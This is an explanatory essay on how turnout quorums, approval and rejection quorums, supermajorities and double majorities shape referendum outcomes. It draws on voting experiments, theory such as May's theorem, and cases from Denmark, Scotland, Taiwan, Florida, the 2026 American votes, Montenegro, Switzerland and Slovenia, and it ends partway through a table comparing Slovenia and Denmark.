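The turnout quorum led opponents to abstain in all four cases. When they expected to be a large majority, it reduced overall turnout from about 54% to 39%. Under the approval quorum, voting rates stayed close to those without any quorum. The clearest exception was that opponents who expected to be a large majority voted 58% of the time instead of 66%. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues suggest that these students expected the other side to miss the quorum, which is the useless-vote problem on a small scale.

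Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues count a student as boycotting if they named a price of zero, meaning they would vote only if it cost nothing. Only the turnout quorum made opponents significantly more likely to boycott. The study's regression implies that a typical opponent who expected to be in a clear minority had about a 2% chance of boycotting with no quorum or an approval quorum, but about 32% with a turnout quorum.

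The payoffs help explain the difference. An opponent whose vote cost nothing gained 25 points by voting, but lost 425 if that vote allowed the proposal to pass. About a 6% chance of that was enough to outweigh the reward. Under an approval quorum there was no such risk, so a student with a low voting cost had no reason to abstain. In the model, the reward leaves only one equilibrium under the approval quorum, compared with up to three under the turnout quorum.

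Civic duty is a plausible explanation for why approval quorums produced boycotts in the first experiment but not in the second. However, neither experiment tested it by giving the reward to some groups and withholding it from others. How much duty to assume is also partly a guess. To justify a figure of one in four, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues cite American local elections in which turnout is below 30%, and surveys in which about half of respondents disagree that people who don't care about the result should abstain.

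Evidence from actual referendums gives the second experiment some support. The study of referendums in EU countries that linked turnout quorums with more abstention found no such link for approval quorums, but this comparison relies on the few countries that have approval quorums for national votes. The experiments also left out parties, which is a serious omission if Herrera and Mattozzi are right that parties largely determine turnout. Votes among nine students can't show whether a party would pay to bring out millions of people whose votes it expected to be useless.

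### Which side gains?

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues used the voting rates to calculate how much each quorum changes the existing policy's chance of winning, in percentage points. The columns show how many of the nine voters actually oppose and support change.

| | 6 oppose, 3 support | 5 oppose, 4 support | 4 oppose, 5 support | 3 oppose, 6 support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the existing policy wins, no quorum | 89% | 66% | 34% | 11% |
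| Change with a turnout quorum | −5 | −5 | +4 | +11 |
| Change with an approval quorum | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Change with a rejection quorum | +7 | +15 | +18 | +9 |

In every column, the turnout quorum makes it more likely that the side with fewer supporters wins. If six of the nine want change, the chance that the existing policy survives rises from 11% to 22%. If six oppose change, the chance that the change passes anyway rises from 11% to 16%, because many opponents stay at home.

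The approval quorum helps the existing policy by the same modest amount in every column, so mistakes become less likely when most people oppose change and more likely when most want it. A lawmaker who considers a mistaken change worse than a mistaken delay could reasonably accept that, but it is much harder to think of a purpose that the turnout quorum's pattern would serve.

These percentages come from electorates of nine with one particular quorum, so they don't apply to a national vote. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size. In a large electorate, an approval quorum that can't be met helps the existing policy by far more than four points.

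### The rejection quorum

The rejection quorum in the experiment grew out of a proposal by Laruelle and Valenciano. It gives opponents a target of their own. If *r* is the quorum, a proposal passes only if

*y* > 1/2 and (1 − *y*) × *T* < *r*,

where *y* is the Yes share and *T* is turnout. With a 30% rejection quorum in an electorate of 1,000,000, 300,000 No votes defeat a proposal even if 400,000 people vote Yes. (Slovenian law uses the same name for a different rule.)

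Unlike an approval quorum, a rejection quorum can change the result only when turnout is more than twice the quorum. At lower turnouts, a No side that reached the quorum would already have a majority. A rejection quorum therefore doesn't protect against a small group of voters deciding for everyone else. The proposal in the example would pass with 40,000 Yes votes and 10,000 No votes.

A rejection quorum gives opponents a reason to vote. In the experiment, when five in nine were expected to favour change, opponents' voting rate rose from 46% to 61%. Supporters' rate fell from 67% to 53%, perhaps because no number of Yes votes can overcome a rejection quorum once opponents have reached it. Overall turnout hardly changed.

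Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recommend this rule for decisions that need a broad consensus, and they note that lawmakers had not yet tried it. They deliberately set a high quorum of four out of nine voters, since five would be a majority. With this quorum, when five voters wanted change and four opposed it, the existing policy's chance of winning rose from 34% to 52%, which made the minority slightly more likely to win than the majority. That may be acceptable for a secession or a change to minority rights, but it is harder to justify for an ordinary law.

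### What an approval quorum costs

An approval quorum can defeat a proposal that most people who vote support. In the four votes below, Yes won a majority but missed the quorum.

| Vote | Turnout | Yes share | Yes votes as a share of the electorate | Quorum | Yes share needed at that turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark 1939, constitutional amendment | 48.9% | 91.9% | 44.5% | 45% | 93% |
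| Scotland 1979, devolution | 63.6% | 51.6% | 32.9% | 40% | 63% |
| San Marino 2003, preference votes | 35.1% | 80.7% | 27.7% | 32% | 93% |
| Taiwan 2025, nuclear plant | 29.5% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 25% | 85% |

In May 1939 Danes voted on a new constitution that would have abolished the upper house of parliament. Only about 4% of the electorate voted No, yet the proposal missed the approval quorum by half a percentage point. If one in nine non-voters supported it, most of the electorate was in favour. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues include research on Denmark among the reports they cite of mass abstention under approval quorums, so opponents there may well have seen no point in voting.

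But their abstention did not defeat the proposal. It would have fallen just as far short of the required Yes votes if every absent opponent had voted No. In Italy in 1999, by contrast, more No votes would have let the proposal pass. In 1953 Denmark voted on another new constitution, which met the 45% requirement by less than a point and lowered it to 40% for future amendments.

In Scotland's March 1979 referendum on setting up its own assembly, about 1.23 million people voted Yes and 1.15 million voted No. Parliament had required ministers to put the repeal of the devolution law before it if fewer than 40% of the electorate voted Yes. The Yes vote fell short of that threshold, and Parliament repealed the law later that year, after a change of government.

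Nearly 31% of the Scottish electorate voted No, although their votes could not affect whether the Yes side reached 40%. Opponents had other reasons to vote, since the referendum was advisory and a clear No majority would have settled the argument. Still, the result shows that opponents can vote in large numbers under an approval quorum. Turnout would also have met a 50% turnout quorum, but under that rule opponents could have won by staying at home, because Yes voters made up only a third of the electorate.

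The case that the quorum frustrated a majority is weaker in Scotland than in Denmark. Most of the Scottish electorate favoured the assembly only if at least about 47% of those who stayed at home supported it. That is quite possible, but we can't tell from the vote. In 1997, 74% of voters backed a Scottish parliament in a new referendum without the 40% condition.

Taiwan has used both kinds of quorum. Until the end of 2017 a referendum there needed a turnout of 50%, and all six national questions had fallen short. Two of them were held alongside the presidential election of March 2004. Turnout was about 80% for the presidency but only 45% for the referendum, which the opposition had urged people to boycott. More than a third of the electorate voted yes on each question, so both would have met the 25% approval quorum that Taiwan adopted later. The new rule first applied in November 2018, when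 seven of ten questions passed on the same day as local elections.

An approval quorum stops opponents from winning by staying at home, but a proposal can still fail if too few of its supporters vote. This happened under the newer rule in August 2025, in a vote on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. The proposal needed about 5 million Yes votes and received about 4.34 million, with about 1.51 million people voting No. Seven districts also voted that day on recalling their legislators, but there was no nationwide election to bring people to the polls.

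In August 2003, San Marino's citizens voted on reducing the number of preference votes from three to one. The proposal received 8,755 Yes votes and 2,091 No votes, but it failed because the law required Yes votes from 32% of registered voters, or 10,105. At that turnout, it needed about 93% of the vote to pass. San Marino eventually abolished the quorum.

The country later lowered the quorum to 25%. In May 2016 voters approved a single preference vote, although it received 8,688 votes in favour, 67 fewer than in 2003, and far more votes against than it had then. On the same day they voted to abolish the quorum itself. That proposal won 58.6% of the vote and the support of 27.4% of the electorate, which was enough to pass under the 25% rule but not under the old one.

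## What do supermajorities do that quorums do not?

Whether a proposal reaches a supermajority depends only on the balance of Yes and No votes, so people who stay at home don't count. At a 60% threshold, each No vote offsets one and a half Yes votes, and at two thirds it offsets two. San Marino's 2016 proposal to abolish its quorum won 58.6% of the vote, so it would have failed under a 60% supermajority at any turnout.

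The table returns to the example of 320,000 Yes votes in an electorate of 1,000,000.

| No votes | Yes share | 50% turnout quorum | 60% supermajority | Two-thirds supermajority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 76.2% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 190,000 | 62.7% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 220,000 | 59.3% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 330,000 | 49.2% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

As No votes increase, the proposal goes from failing to passing and back to failing under the turnout quorum, but only from passing to failing under a supermajority rule. A supermajority rule has no quorum, so opponents can't gain by staying at home. They also need fewer votes than under simple majority rule. With a 60% threshold, 213,334 No votes defeat the 320,000 Yes votes. An approval quorum also ensures that a No vote never helps the proposal, but at low turnout opponents can't affect the result by voting. Under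 a supermajority rule, they have a reason to vote at any level of turnout.

On the other hand, a supermajority requirement sets no minimum for participation. In the same electorate, 3,000 Yes votes against 1,000 No votes would meet either supermajority. The Marshall Islands changed their constitution with the support of about 7% of registered voters.

### Can a supermajority replace a turnout quorum?

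Herrera and Mattozzi argue that a legislature that wants to avoid boycotts cannot replace its turnout quorum with an equivalent supermajority, because the support a reform needs under a quorum depends on how much the parties care about the result.

In their model of two campaigning parties, opponents often respond to a quorum by staying at home, so the reform party has to reach the quorum alone. The more that party values winning, the harder it campaigns and the less public support it needs. The table applies the earlier numerical example to different stakes, using the turnout each contest would have without a quorum as a measure of public interest.

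| Value of winning to each party | Turnout without a quorum | Support needed, 40% turnout quorum | Support needed, 60% supermajority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Cannot pass | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 57.4% | 60% |
| 10 | 71% | 48.3% | 60% |
| 20 | 83% | 44.5% | 60% |
| 50 | 93% | 50% | 60% |

When the stakes are lowest, the reform party gives up. When they are highest, the status quo party campaigns too, turnout easily meets the quorum and an ordinary majority decides. Each row has a required level of support that would match the quorum, but no single level matches every row, and in two rows the matching level is below one half.

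The last column is constant because both parties still have a reason to campaign under a supermajority. If they have equal stakes, they spend the same amount and bring out the same share of their supporters, so the vote splits the same way as the electorate, and reform passes if 60% of the electorate favours it. In the original example, where winning is worth 4, a 60% supermajority lowers turnout only from 50% to 49%. With unequal stakes, one side would bring out a larger share of its supporters and the required support would move away from 60%, but opponents would still gain nothing from a boycott.

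### What simple majority rule treats equally

Kenneth May's theorem, from *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), identifies what a supermajority gives up. May considered votes between two options and set four conditions:

- The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so swapping two people's ballots changes nothing.
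- It treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It responds to votes. If an option is winning or level and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. A supermajority rule does not treat the options alike. Under a 60% rule, the default wins whether 55% vote Yes or 55% vote No. An approval quorum fails the same condition. A turnout quorum breaks the last condition as well, because an extra No vote can turn a failed proposal into a successful one.

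May's theorem assumes a rule that treats both options alike. Someone who thinks a mistaken change does more damage than a mistaken delay has a reason to reject that condition. The theorem also leaves out how strongly people feel and how much they know. But it does give a good reason to expect defenders of a supermajority to explain why this particular default deserves extra protection.

### Cycles and the 64% rule

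With three or more possible policies, simple majority votes can keep replacing one policy with another. Suppose a third of voters rank three tax plans in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever plan is law, a majority would vote to replace it.

In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff set out conditions under which a supermajority prevents this. They treat each policy as a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and assume that voters prefer whichever policy is closer to their own ideal. They also assume that the distribution of these ideals is concave, which roughly means that opinion is thickest around a single centre and thins out steadily away from it.

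Under these assumptions, any proposal that wins more than about 63.2% of the vote must be closer to the average voter's ideal than the policy it replaces. Each successful proposal therefore brings policy nearer to that point, so policy can never return to where it started. No proposal can beat the average voter's ideal itself. With *n* issues, the exact bound is

1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n*.

The required majority is 50% for one issue, 55.6% for two and 57.8% for three, and it approaches 63.2% as the number of issues grows. A 64% rule is therefore enough for any number of issues.

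The assumption about opinion is demanding. It rules out three separate blocs of voters like those in the tax example, where a 64% rule wouldn't stop the cycle because every step wins two thirds of the vote. Countries split into hostile camps are often the most anxious to have a supermajority, but the result is least likely to apply to them. A single Yes/No referendum can't cycle, so the argument matters only where voters can return to the same subject repeatedly. A rule that stops policy from cycling may also keep it stuck far from what the average voter wants.

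### Why near-unanimity can produce more mistakes

When each voter has a little evidence about whether a change would work, requiring nearly everyone to agree may not be a safe way to avoid bad changes. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). They wrote about juries, but their reasoning applies to any group that votes on whether to act.

Suppose you and eleven other people want to adopt a good change and reject a bad one. Each of you has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and you can't discuss it. Under a unanimity rule, your vote matters only if the other eleven all vote Yes. If your evidence is against the change, you might reason that eleven Yes votes are probably better evidence than yours, and vote Yes as well. But the others are reasoning the same way, so their Yes votes are weaker evidence than they seem.

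The table gives the chance of each mistake when everyone votes strategically, good and bad changes are equally likely, and both mistakes are equally serious.

| Yes votes needed out of 12 | A bad change passes | A good change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4% | 12% |
| 8 | 6% | 17% |
| 11 | 17% | 36% |
| 12 | 21% | 48% |

Both kinds of mistake become more common as the threshold rises. If everyone followed their own evidence, unanimity would let a bad change through only about once in two million votes, but it would block almost 99% of good ones.

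Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that with any fixed threshold below 100%, both mistakes become vanishingly rare as the group grows, but that neither disappears under unanimity. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of near-unanimity in committees and juries, but little reason to oppose a 60% rule in a national referendum. It also assumes that voters share the same aim and don't talk to each other, whereas most referendums divide people who want different things and follow months of public argument.

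Laboratory evidence supports only part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict against their own evidence, as the theory predicts. But these groups wrongly convicted less often than groups under majority rule.

In a large electorate, a high threshold can also block the right policy when nobody votes strategically. *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making* (Heese, 2026) studies votes that limit which policies a government may choose. Suppose the government may adopt an ambitious policy only if more than 85% vote for it. Even if the policy is right, perhaps only 60% of voters have evidence in its favour. An honest vote then falls short, and the government learns that the policy is right but cannot adopt it. If many voters think the government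 is too cautious, they may instead vote Yes whatever their evidence suggests, which clears the threshold and forces an ambitious policy even when it is wrong.

Heese also considers referendums that authorise a departure from the default but let the government choose the replacement. For these referendums, a simple majority rule gives the best worst-case result. Heese's main model, like the jury model, assumes that everyone would agree on the right policy if they knew the facts, so it doesn't address changes that benefit some people at the expense of others.

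### Which minorities does a supermajority protect?

When people do want different things, the usual argument for a supermajority is that it protects whoever would lose from the change. Under a 60% rule, opponents can block a proposal with just over 40% of the votes. But a small minority still needs allies. If a group makes up 10% of voters and all of them vote No, they can stop a proposal under simple majority rule only if at least 44% of the other voters join them. Under a 60% rule, they need just over a third of the other voters.

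Anthony McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, objects that supermajority rules protect only minorities who prefer the default. A minority that suffers under existing law needs 60% of the vote instead of 50% to change it. No rule can protect every minority this way at once, since one group's veto can block changes that another group wants. McGann argues that simple majority rule protects minorities differently, because losers can win over part of the winning coalition and reverse the decision later. On this view, the cycles that Caplin and Nalebuff wanted to prevent are useful, because a majority that may be replaced has some reason to be restrained.

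In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg adds that a supermajority rule protects powerful minorities as well as vulnerable ones. Wealthy taxpayers get the same veto as a persecuted religious group if they can gather enough votes. She would rather slow important decisions with delays and further deliberation, then let a majority decide.

Defenders of supermajorities can reply that the status quo already includes some rights. In 2008 California ended same-sex marriage by amending its constitution with 52.2% of the vote, which a 55% supermajority requirement would have prevented. On the same day, however, Florida banned same-sex marriage with 61.9%, despite requiring 60%. A supermajority requirement therefore protects such rights only if the majority against them is fairly small.

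A stronger reply is that McGann's safeguard depends on the losers getting another chance, and they don't get one if the decision can't be undone, as with secession. People have also often built their lives around an existing right, so taking it away may do more harm than delaying a new one. These are good reasons to require a supermajority for secession or for removing basic rights. They don't apply to most taxes and ordinary laws, where McGann and Schwartzberg have the better argument.

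### Florida and Ohio

Florida has required 60% of the vote for constitutional amendments since 2006, when 57.8% of voters approved the rule. In November 2024, four of the six amendments on its ballot won a majority but failed because they fell short of 60%. The table adds another from November 2026, which fell short by less than a percentage point, according to *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote* (Venkatasubban, 2026).

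| Florida amendment | Yes share | Yes votes per No vote (1.5 needed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to hunt and fish, 2024 | 67.3% | 2.06 | Passed |
| Inflation adjustment to a homeowners' tax exemption, 2024 | 66.0% | 1.94 | Passed |
| Larger state reserve fund, 2026 | 59.3% | 1.46 | Failed |
| Abortion rights, 2024 | 57.2% | 1.34 | Failed |
| Legal recreational cannabis, 2024 | 55.9% | 1.27 | Failed |
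| Party labels in school board elections, 2024 | 54.9% | 1.22 | Failed |
| End of public campaign finance, 2024 | 50.4% | 1.02 | Failed |

The rule has blocked proposals from both sides of politics. Citizens' campaigns put abortion and cannabis on the ballot, while the Republican legislature proposed the changes to school board elections and campaign finance. In the abortion vote, the default was a state law that banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, so the supermajority protected the 42.8% who voted No. If the constitution had already contained a right to abortion, the 60% rule would have protected its supporters.

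In August 2023, Ohio's legislature asked voters to raise the requirement for constitutional amendments from a simple majority to 60%, and 57.1% voted No. Three months later, Ohioans added abortion rights to their constitution with 56.8% of the vote. Had the August proposal passed, that amendment would have failed, as Florida's did a year later with a slightly larger share of the vote.

### The American votes of 2026

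Legislators and campaigners in other states have since tried the same thing and also failed. In November 2026 voters in South Dakota, North Dakota, Utah and California each rejected a proposed supermajority requirement. Sabino (2026), in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*, describes these votes as part of a longer dispute, in which mostly Republican legislatures have responded to successful initiatives on abortion and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by making initiatives harder.

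South Dakotans voted by 57.6% to 42.4% against requiring 60% for constitutional amendments. This was the legislature's third attempt in eight years to introduce a supermajority rule, according to *Republicans Get More Backing for Amendment L/60% Threshold in Smaller Counties* (2026) on Dakota Free Press, a blog that opposes such rules. In 2018, 54.3% voted against a 55% requirement, and in 2022, 67.4% voted against a 60% requirement for measures that raised taxes or cost the state at least $10 million. North Dakotans also voted on requiring 60% for constitutional amendments, and the unofficial count in Minot Daily News' *Constitutional measures headed for defeat* (2026) was 123,715 against and 96,433 in favour.

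Both Dakotas considered a 60% rule, which could have blocked nearly every measure in South Dakota but few in North Dakota. DeCock (2026) found in *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?* that none of the measures South Dakotans passed in the previous five years had won more than 60%. In North Dakota, most of the recent amendments had won more than 60%, according to KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026).

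The North Dakota campaign also shows why thresholds are hard to discuss as neutral procedure. Governor Kelly Armstrong argued that the constitution was too easy to change and that wealthy groups from other states were exploiting this. Opponents said that a 60% threshold would give a veto to a minority of 40% plus one vote. Some anti-abortion campaigners supported the measure because it would hinder a possible future initiative on abortion rights. Both sides raised well over a million dollars, and much of the opposition's money came from a group based in Washington, D.C.

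Two of the November proposals concerned taxes. Winger (2026), in *Utah Voters Defeat Ballot Measure that would have Made it More Difficult*, reports that Utah's would have required 60% for citizens' initiatives on tax. California's Proposition 43 would have required two thirds for local taxes that citizens propose for a particular purpose, such as fire services. Yu (2026), in *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*, explains that Californians approved a two-thirds rule for such taxes in 1996, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that it covered only taxes that local officials put on the ballot. Since then, several citizen-proposed taxes have passed with a simple majority. Because Proposition 43 was defeated, the same tax still needs two thirds if a city council proposes it and just over half if residents collect signatures for it. A No vote offsets two Yes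 votes in the first case and one in the second, a difference that is hard to justify by the tax's effect on the people who pay it.

These defeats show that voters don't like giving up their own power. They are weak evidence of whether supermajorities work well, since people rarely vote to make their own future proposals harder to pass. Florida's voters did so in 2006, however.

### Montenegro's 55%

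Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum is a better argument for supermajorities. The country was deeply divided over whether to leave its union with Serbia, and parties that wanted to keep the union had threatened to boycott the vote. The European Union proposed a threshold of 55%, and those parties agreed to take part. In May, on a turnout of about 86%, 55.5% voted for independence, roughly 2,000 votes more than the threshold required.

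The rules also required a turnout above 50%. Yes voters made up only about 47.6% of the electorate, so opponents could have saved the union by all staying at home. They couldn't have known this beforehand, and the 55% threshold gave them a realistic chance of winning at the polls. They may also have worried that a boycott would look bad to the European Union. Whatever their reasons, they voted, and Serbia recognised the new state within weeks.

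The 55% threshold could easily have failed to settle the dispute. If 54% had voted Yes, most voters would have chosen independence without getting it, and the argument over the union would surely have continued. The threshold was valuable mainly because both sides accepted it before they knew the result. A different figure might have worked as well if both sides had accepted it in advance.

### Double majorities

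A national supermajority depends on how many voters agree, not where they live. A proposal could reach 60% with overwhelming support in a few large cities and almost none elsewhere. A double majority prevents this by requiring the proposal to win in most regions as well as nationally.

In November 2020 Swiss voters voted on whether to make companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by their subsidiaries abroad. The proposal won 50.7% of the national vote but failed because it won only 8.5 of the 23 cantonal votes and needed 12. Twenty cantons have a full vote each, and the other six have half a vote each.

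An Australian referendum passes only if it wins a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. In 1977 a proposal for simultaneous elections to both houses of parliament won 62.2% of the national vote, which would have met a 60% supermajority, but it failed because it carried only three states. Yes fell just short of half in Queensland and Western Australia. Five Australian proposals have won the national vote but failed in the states. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so low turnout played no part.

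Double majorities violate a different condition on May's list, that all voters be treated alike. A supermajority counts every No vote equally, wherever the voter lives. Under the Swiss rule, the canton of Uri, with fewer than 30,000 voters, has as much weight in the cantonal count as Zurich, with more than 900,000. Swapping the ballots of two people in different cantons can change the result.

Supporters accept this inequality because it keeps larger regions from outvoting smaller ones. Whether it protects minorities depends on where they live and what they want. In the Swiss vote of 2020, Italian-speaking Ticino and most French-speaking cantons voted Yes, but the double majority rule allowed smaller German-speaking cantons to block the proposal against the wishes of much of the country's linguistic minority.

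The more regions a proposal has to win, the smaller the group that can stop it. In August 2026 Missourians rejected a plan that would have required citizens' initiatives to win a majority in each of the state's eight US House districts. The plan received 19.7% of the vote, according to Winger (2026), in *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*. If each district cast the same number of votes, opponents could have blocked an initiative with just over half the votes in one district, or about 6.3% of the votes in the state. A statewide supermajority rule would give so small a group a veto only if it required nearly 94% of the vote.

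## Whom does a threshold protect when citizens vote to block a new law?

A threshold that makes it harder to win a veto referendum protects the new law. The people who have to meet it want to keep things as they are, whereas in most of the votes described so far they wanted change.

Suppose the electorate is 1,000,000 people and the threshold is 20% of the electorate. An approval quorum then requires 200,000 votes for a law when citizens vote on whether to adopt it, and 200,000 votes against it when they vote on whether to veto it. The table shows which policy results when people with the same opinions vote under each rule.

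| Voters who prefer the new law | Voters who prefer the old law | Simple majority | Vote to adopt, 20% quorum | Vote to block, 20% quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 90,000 | New law | Old law | New law |
| 90,000 | 180,000 | Old law | Old law | New law |
| 300,000 | 150,000 | New law | New law | New law |
| 150,000 | 300,000 | Old law | Old law | Old law |

In the second row, voters prefer the old law by two to one but get the new one. A quorum helps the existing policy in a vote to adopt a new law but hurts it in a vote to block one. Supermajority requirements have the same effect. If blocking a law required 60% of the vote, the law would survive with 59% against it.

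### Slovenia's one-fifth rule

Slovenia has tried a veto both with and without a quorum. Today a law is blocked if a majority votes against it and those voters make up at least a fifth of all eligible voters. This condition is an approval quorum on a veto, although the Slovenian legal term is "rejection quorum". For the vote of 6 December 2026, the quorum was 339,525 votes, according to Mladina's *Volivci zavrnili interventni zakon!* (2026).

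Opponents need a share of the vote equal to the larger of one half and 20% divided by turnout.

| Turnout | Share against needed to block the law |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Cannot block |
| 20% | 100% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 30% | 66.7% |
| 35% | 57.1% |
| 40% or more | More than 50% |

Before 2013, Slovenia had no turnout quorum. The upper house, a third of the members of parliament, or 40,000 voters could force a referendum on a law that parliament had passed. The law then needed a majority of those voting, however few. Between 2004 and 2012, Slovenes voted on ten such laws and blocked eight.

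The lowest turnout was in December 2010, when 14.8% of the electorate voted on a law about the public broadcaster. About 72% of voters opposed it, so less than 11% of the electorate overturned a decision of parliament. Six months later, during a debt crisis, voters blocked a pension reform and two other laws on the same day, and the government fell that September. In late 2012 opponents tried to force votes on a state "bad bank" for failing loans and on a holding company for state assets, but the Constitutional Court stopped them.

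Parliament amended the constitution in May 2013. Besides adding the quorum, the amendment allowed only a group of 40,000 voters to call a veto referendum. It also barred these referendums on several subjects, including taxes, the implementation of the budget, treaties, urgent defence and disaster measures, and laws that correct a breach of the constitution.

If the quorum alone had applied to the eight laws that voters blocked between 2004 and 2012, it would have changed the result for only two. These were the broadcasting law and the 2012 Family Code, which would have extended the rights of same-sex couples. About 55% of voters opposed the code on a turnout of 30%, so roughly 16.5% of the electorate voted against it.

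Since the reform there have been twelve votes, and voters have blocked six laws.

| Vote | Turnout | Share of votes against | Votes against as a share of the electorate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives, 2014 | 12% | 67% | 8% | Law stood |
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | 36% | 64% | 23% | Blocked |
| Railway to the port of Koper, 2017 | 21% | 46% | 9% | Law stood |
| The same railway law, repeat vote, 2018 | 15% | About 50% | 7% | Law stood |
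| Waters, July 2021 | 46% | 87% | 40% | Blocked |
| Three laws, November 2022 | 42% | 37–43% | 15–18% | All stood |
| Artists' pensions, May 2025 | 26% | 93% | 24% | Blocked |
| Assisted dying, November 2025 | 41% | 53% | 22% | Blocked |
| Parliamentary inquiries, October 2026 | 54.8% | 51.4% | 28% | Blocked |
| Changes to ten laws, December 2026 | 48.9% | 58.7% | 28% | Blocked |

The quorum clearly saved the archives law, which two thirds of voters rejected. It may also have saved the railway law in 2018, when the vote was almost exactly even. In the other four cases where a law survived, most voters supported it anyway.

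Even so, the share of laws that voters blocked fell from eight in ten to six in twelve. The reform may have discouraged challenges that were unlikely to reach a fifth of the electorate, and it barred challenges to laws on certain subjects. Since people choose which laws to challenge, the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the quorum.

### The votes of 2025

In May 2025, Slovenes voted on a law that gave a pension supplement to artists who had won the highest national awards. The governing parties asked their supporters to stay at home. Turnout was about 25.7%. At that level, opponents needed 78% of the vote to block the law, and they got about 93%.

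Such a lopsided result suggests that many of the law's supporters stayed away, but this couldn't keep the opponents below the quorum, because Slovenia's rule counts only votes against. Under a turnout quorum, votes for the law would also have counted towards the total its opponents needed. The governing parties could hope that a quiet campaign would keep opponents at home too, but about 24% of the electorate voted against the law.

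Voting for the law would probably not have saved it either. Supporters would also have needed about 24% of the electorate to win, and only about 19% voted for the law in the much more prominent vote that November. Like opponents of a change under an ordinary approval quorum, they risked casting useless votes rather than harmful ones.

The November 2025 referendum was on assisted dying. Labud and colleagues recount that voters had backed the idea in a non-binding referendum in 2024, parliament then passed a law, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a binding vote. Around 53% voted against the law, and turnout was 41.08%, according to Primorske novice's *Volilna udeležba do 16. ure 35,53-odstotna, najnižja v volilnem okraju Piran* (2026).

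Votes against the law made up about 22% of the electorate, two points above the quorum. If turnout had been 37% with the same split, the law would have taken effect even though most voters opposed it. The 2024 vote doesn't show that the public changed its mind, since people may favour assisted dying in principle but dislike a particular law.

### October and December 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Slovenia had a new government under Janez Janša, which lost two veto referendums in eight weeks. The law rejected in October would have removed many of the safeguards in parliamentary inquiries, according to *Zakon o parlamentarni preiskavi padel na referendumu* (Majovski, 2026). Supporters were ahead until about 80% of the votes had been counted. *Tudi po današnji posodobitvi izidi referendumov nespremenjeni* (Primorske novice, 2026) gives the final update as 474,898 against and 449,814 for, a margin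 of 25,084.

Turnout was 54.8%, the highest for a veto vote since the reform. Voters were also asked three non-binding questions that day, on welfare payments, the licence fee for public broadcasting, and whether foreigners from outside the EU should vote in local elections. Opponents of the inquiries law needed 339,706 votes, according to Reporter's *(V ŽIVO) Vlada poražena, zakon o parlamentarni preiskavi padel* (2026), and exceeded that by about 135,000. At this turnout the quorum made no difference, so a plain majority decided the result.

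The law at stake in December was much broader. It would have changed ten existing laws, and Reporter's *Referendum: volivci zavrnili interventni zakon* (2026) lists measures including a lower VAT rate on basic foods, a cap on social insurance contributions and lighter taxes for some self-employed people. According to Oslobođenje's *Slovenci na referendumu oborili Janšin paket ekonomskih i socijalnih reformi* (2026), the government said the law would reduce public spending and make the economy more competitive. Unions, opposition parties and campaign groups said it would weaken social protection and favour the rich, above all because the cap would help people earning more than €7,500.

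With 99.3% of ballots counted, 483,148 people had voted against the law and 339,526 for it, on a turnout of 48.92%, according to Gorenjski glas' *V taboru predlagateljev referenduma slavijo* (2026). Blocking the law required 339,525 votes against, which is coincidentally one fewer than the number of votes for it. The votes against were 58.73% of the total and equal to about 28% of the electorate. The remaining postal votes are too few to change the outcome.

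This time the governing side didn't rely on people staying at home. After casting his ballot on referendum day, Janša urged people to vote, as siol.net's *Janša s sporočilom ob oddaji referendumskega glasu* (2026) reported, and the speaker of parliament, Zoran Stevanović, hoped for a high turnout. The opposition had also asked its supporters to vote against the law, according to Primorske novice's *Opozicija pozvala k zavrnitvi interventnega zakona na referendumu* (2026). After opponents easily met the quorum in October, the government could hardly expect to win except by getting more votes.

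Janša said afterwards that people who stayed at home had largely decided the law's fate. About 867,000 people didn't vote, enough to have changed the result. But if all of them had voted, about 58% of them would have had to support the law to save it, compared with the 41% support among those who did vote. The result is not evidence that non-voters were so different.

Janša also argued that this was a referendum on taxes, which the constitution should have ruled out (Žurnal24, *Prva izjava Janeza Janše po očitnem porazu*, 2026). The 2013 reform did exclude tax laws, but this law combined taxes with health, pensions and tourism. According to Igor Kaučič, an expert on referendum law whom Mladina cites, Slovenia had never before faced a referendum on such an omnibus law. Governments can put taxes in the same bill as other matters, so exempting tax laws from referendums leaves open how to treat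 mixed bills.

### Denmark and Ireland

Denmark and Ireland set higher quorums than Slovenia and also make it much harder to call a vote. Neither country lets citizens start one by collecting signatures.

| Country | Who can call a veto vote | Votes against needed, besides a majority | Share needed at 35% turnout | Share needed at 50% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 40,000 voters | 20% of the electorate | 57.1% | More than 50% |
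| Denmark | A third of members of parliament | 30% of the electorate | 85.7% | 60% |
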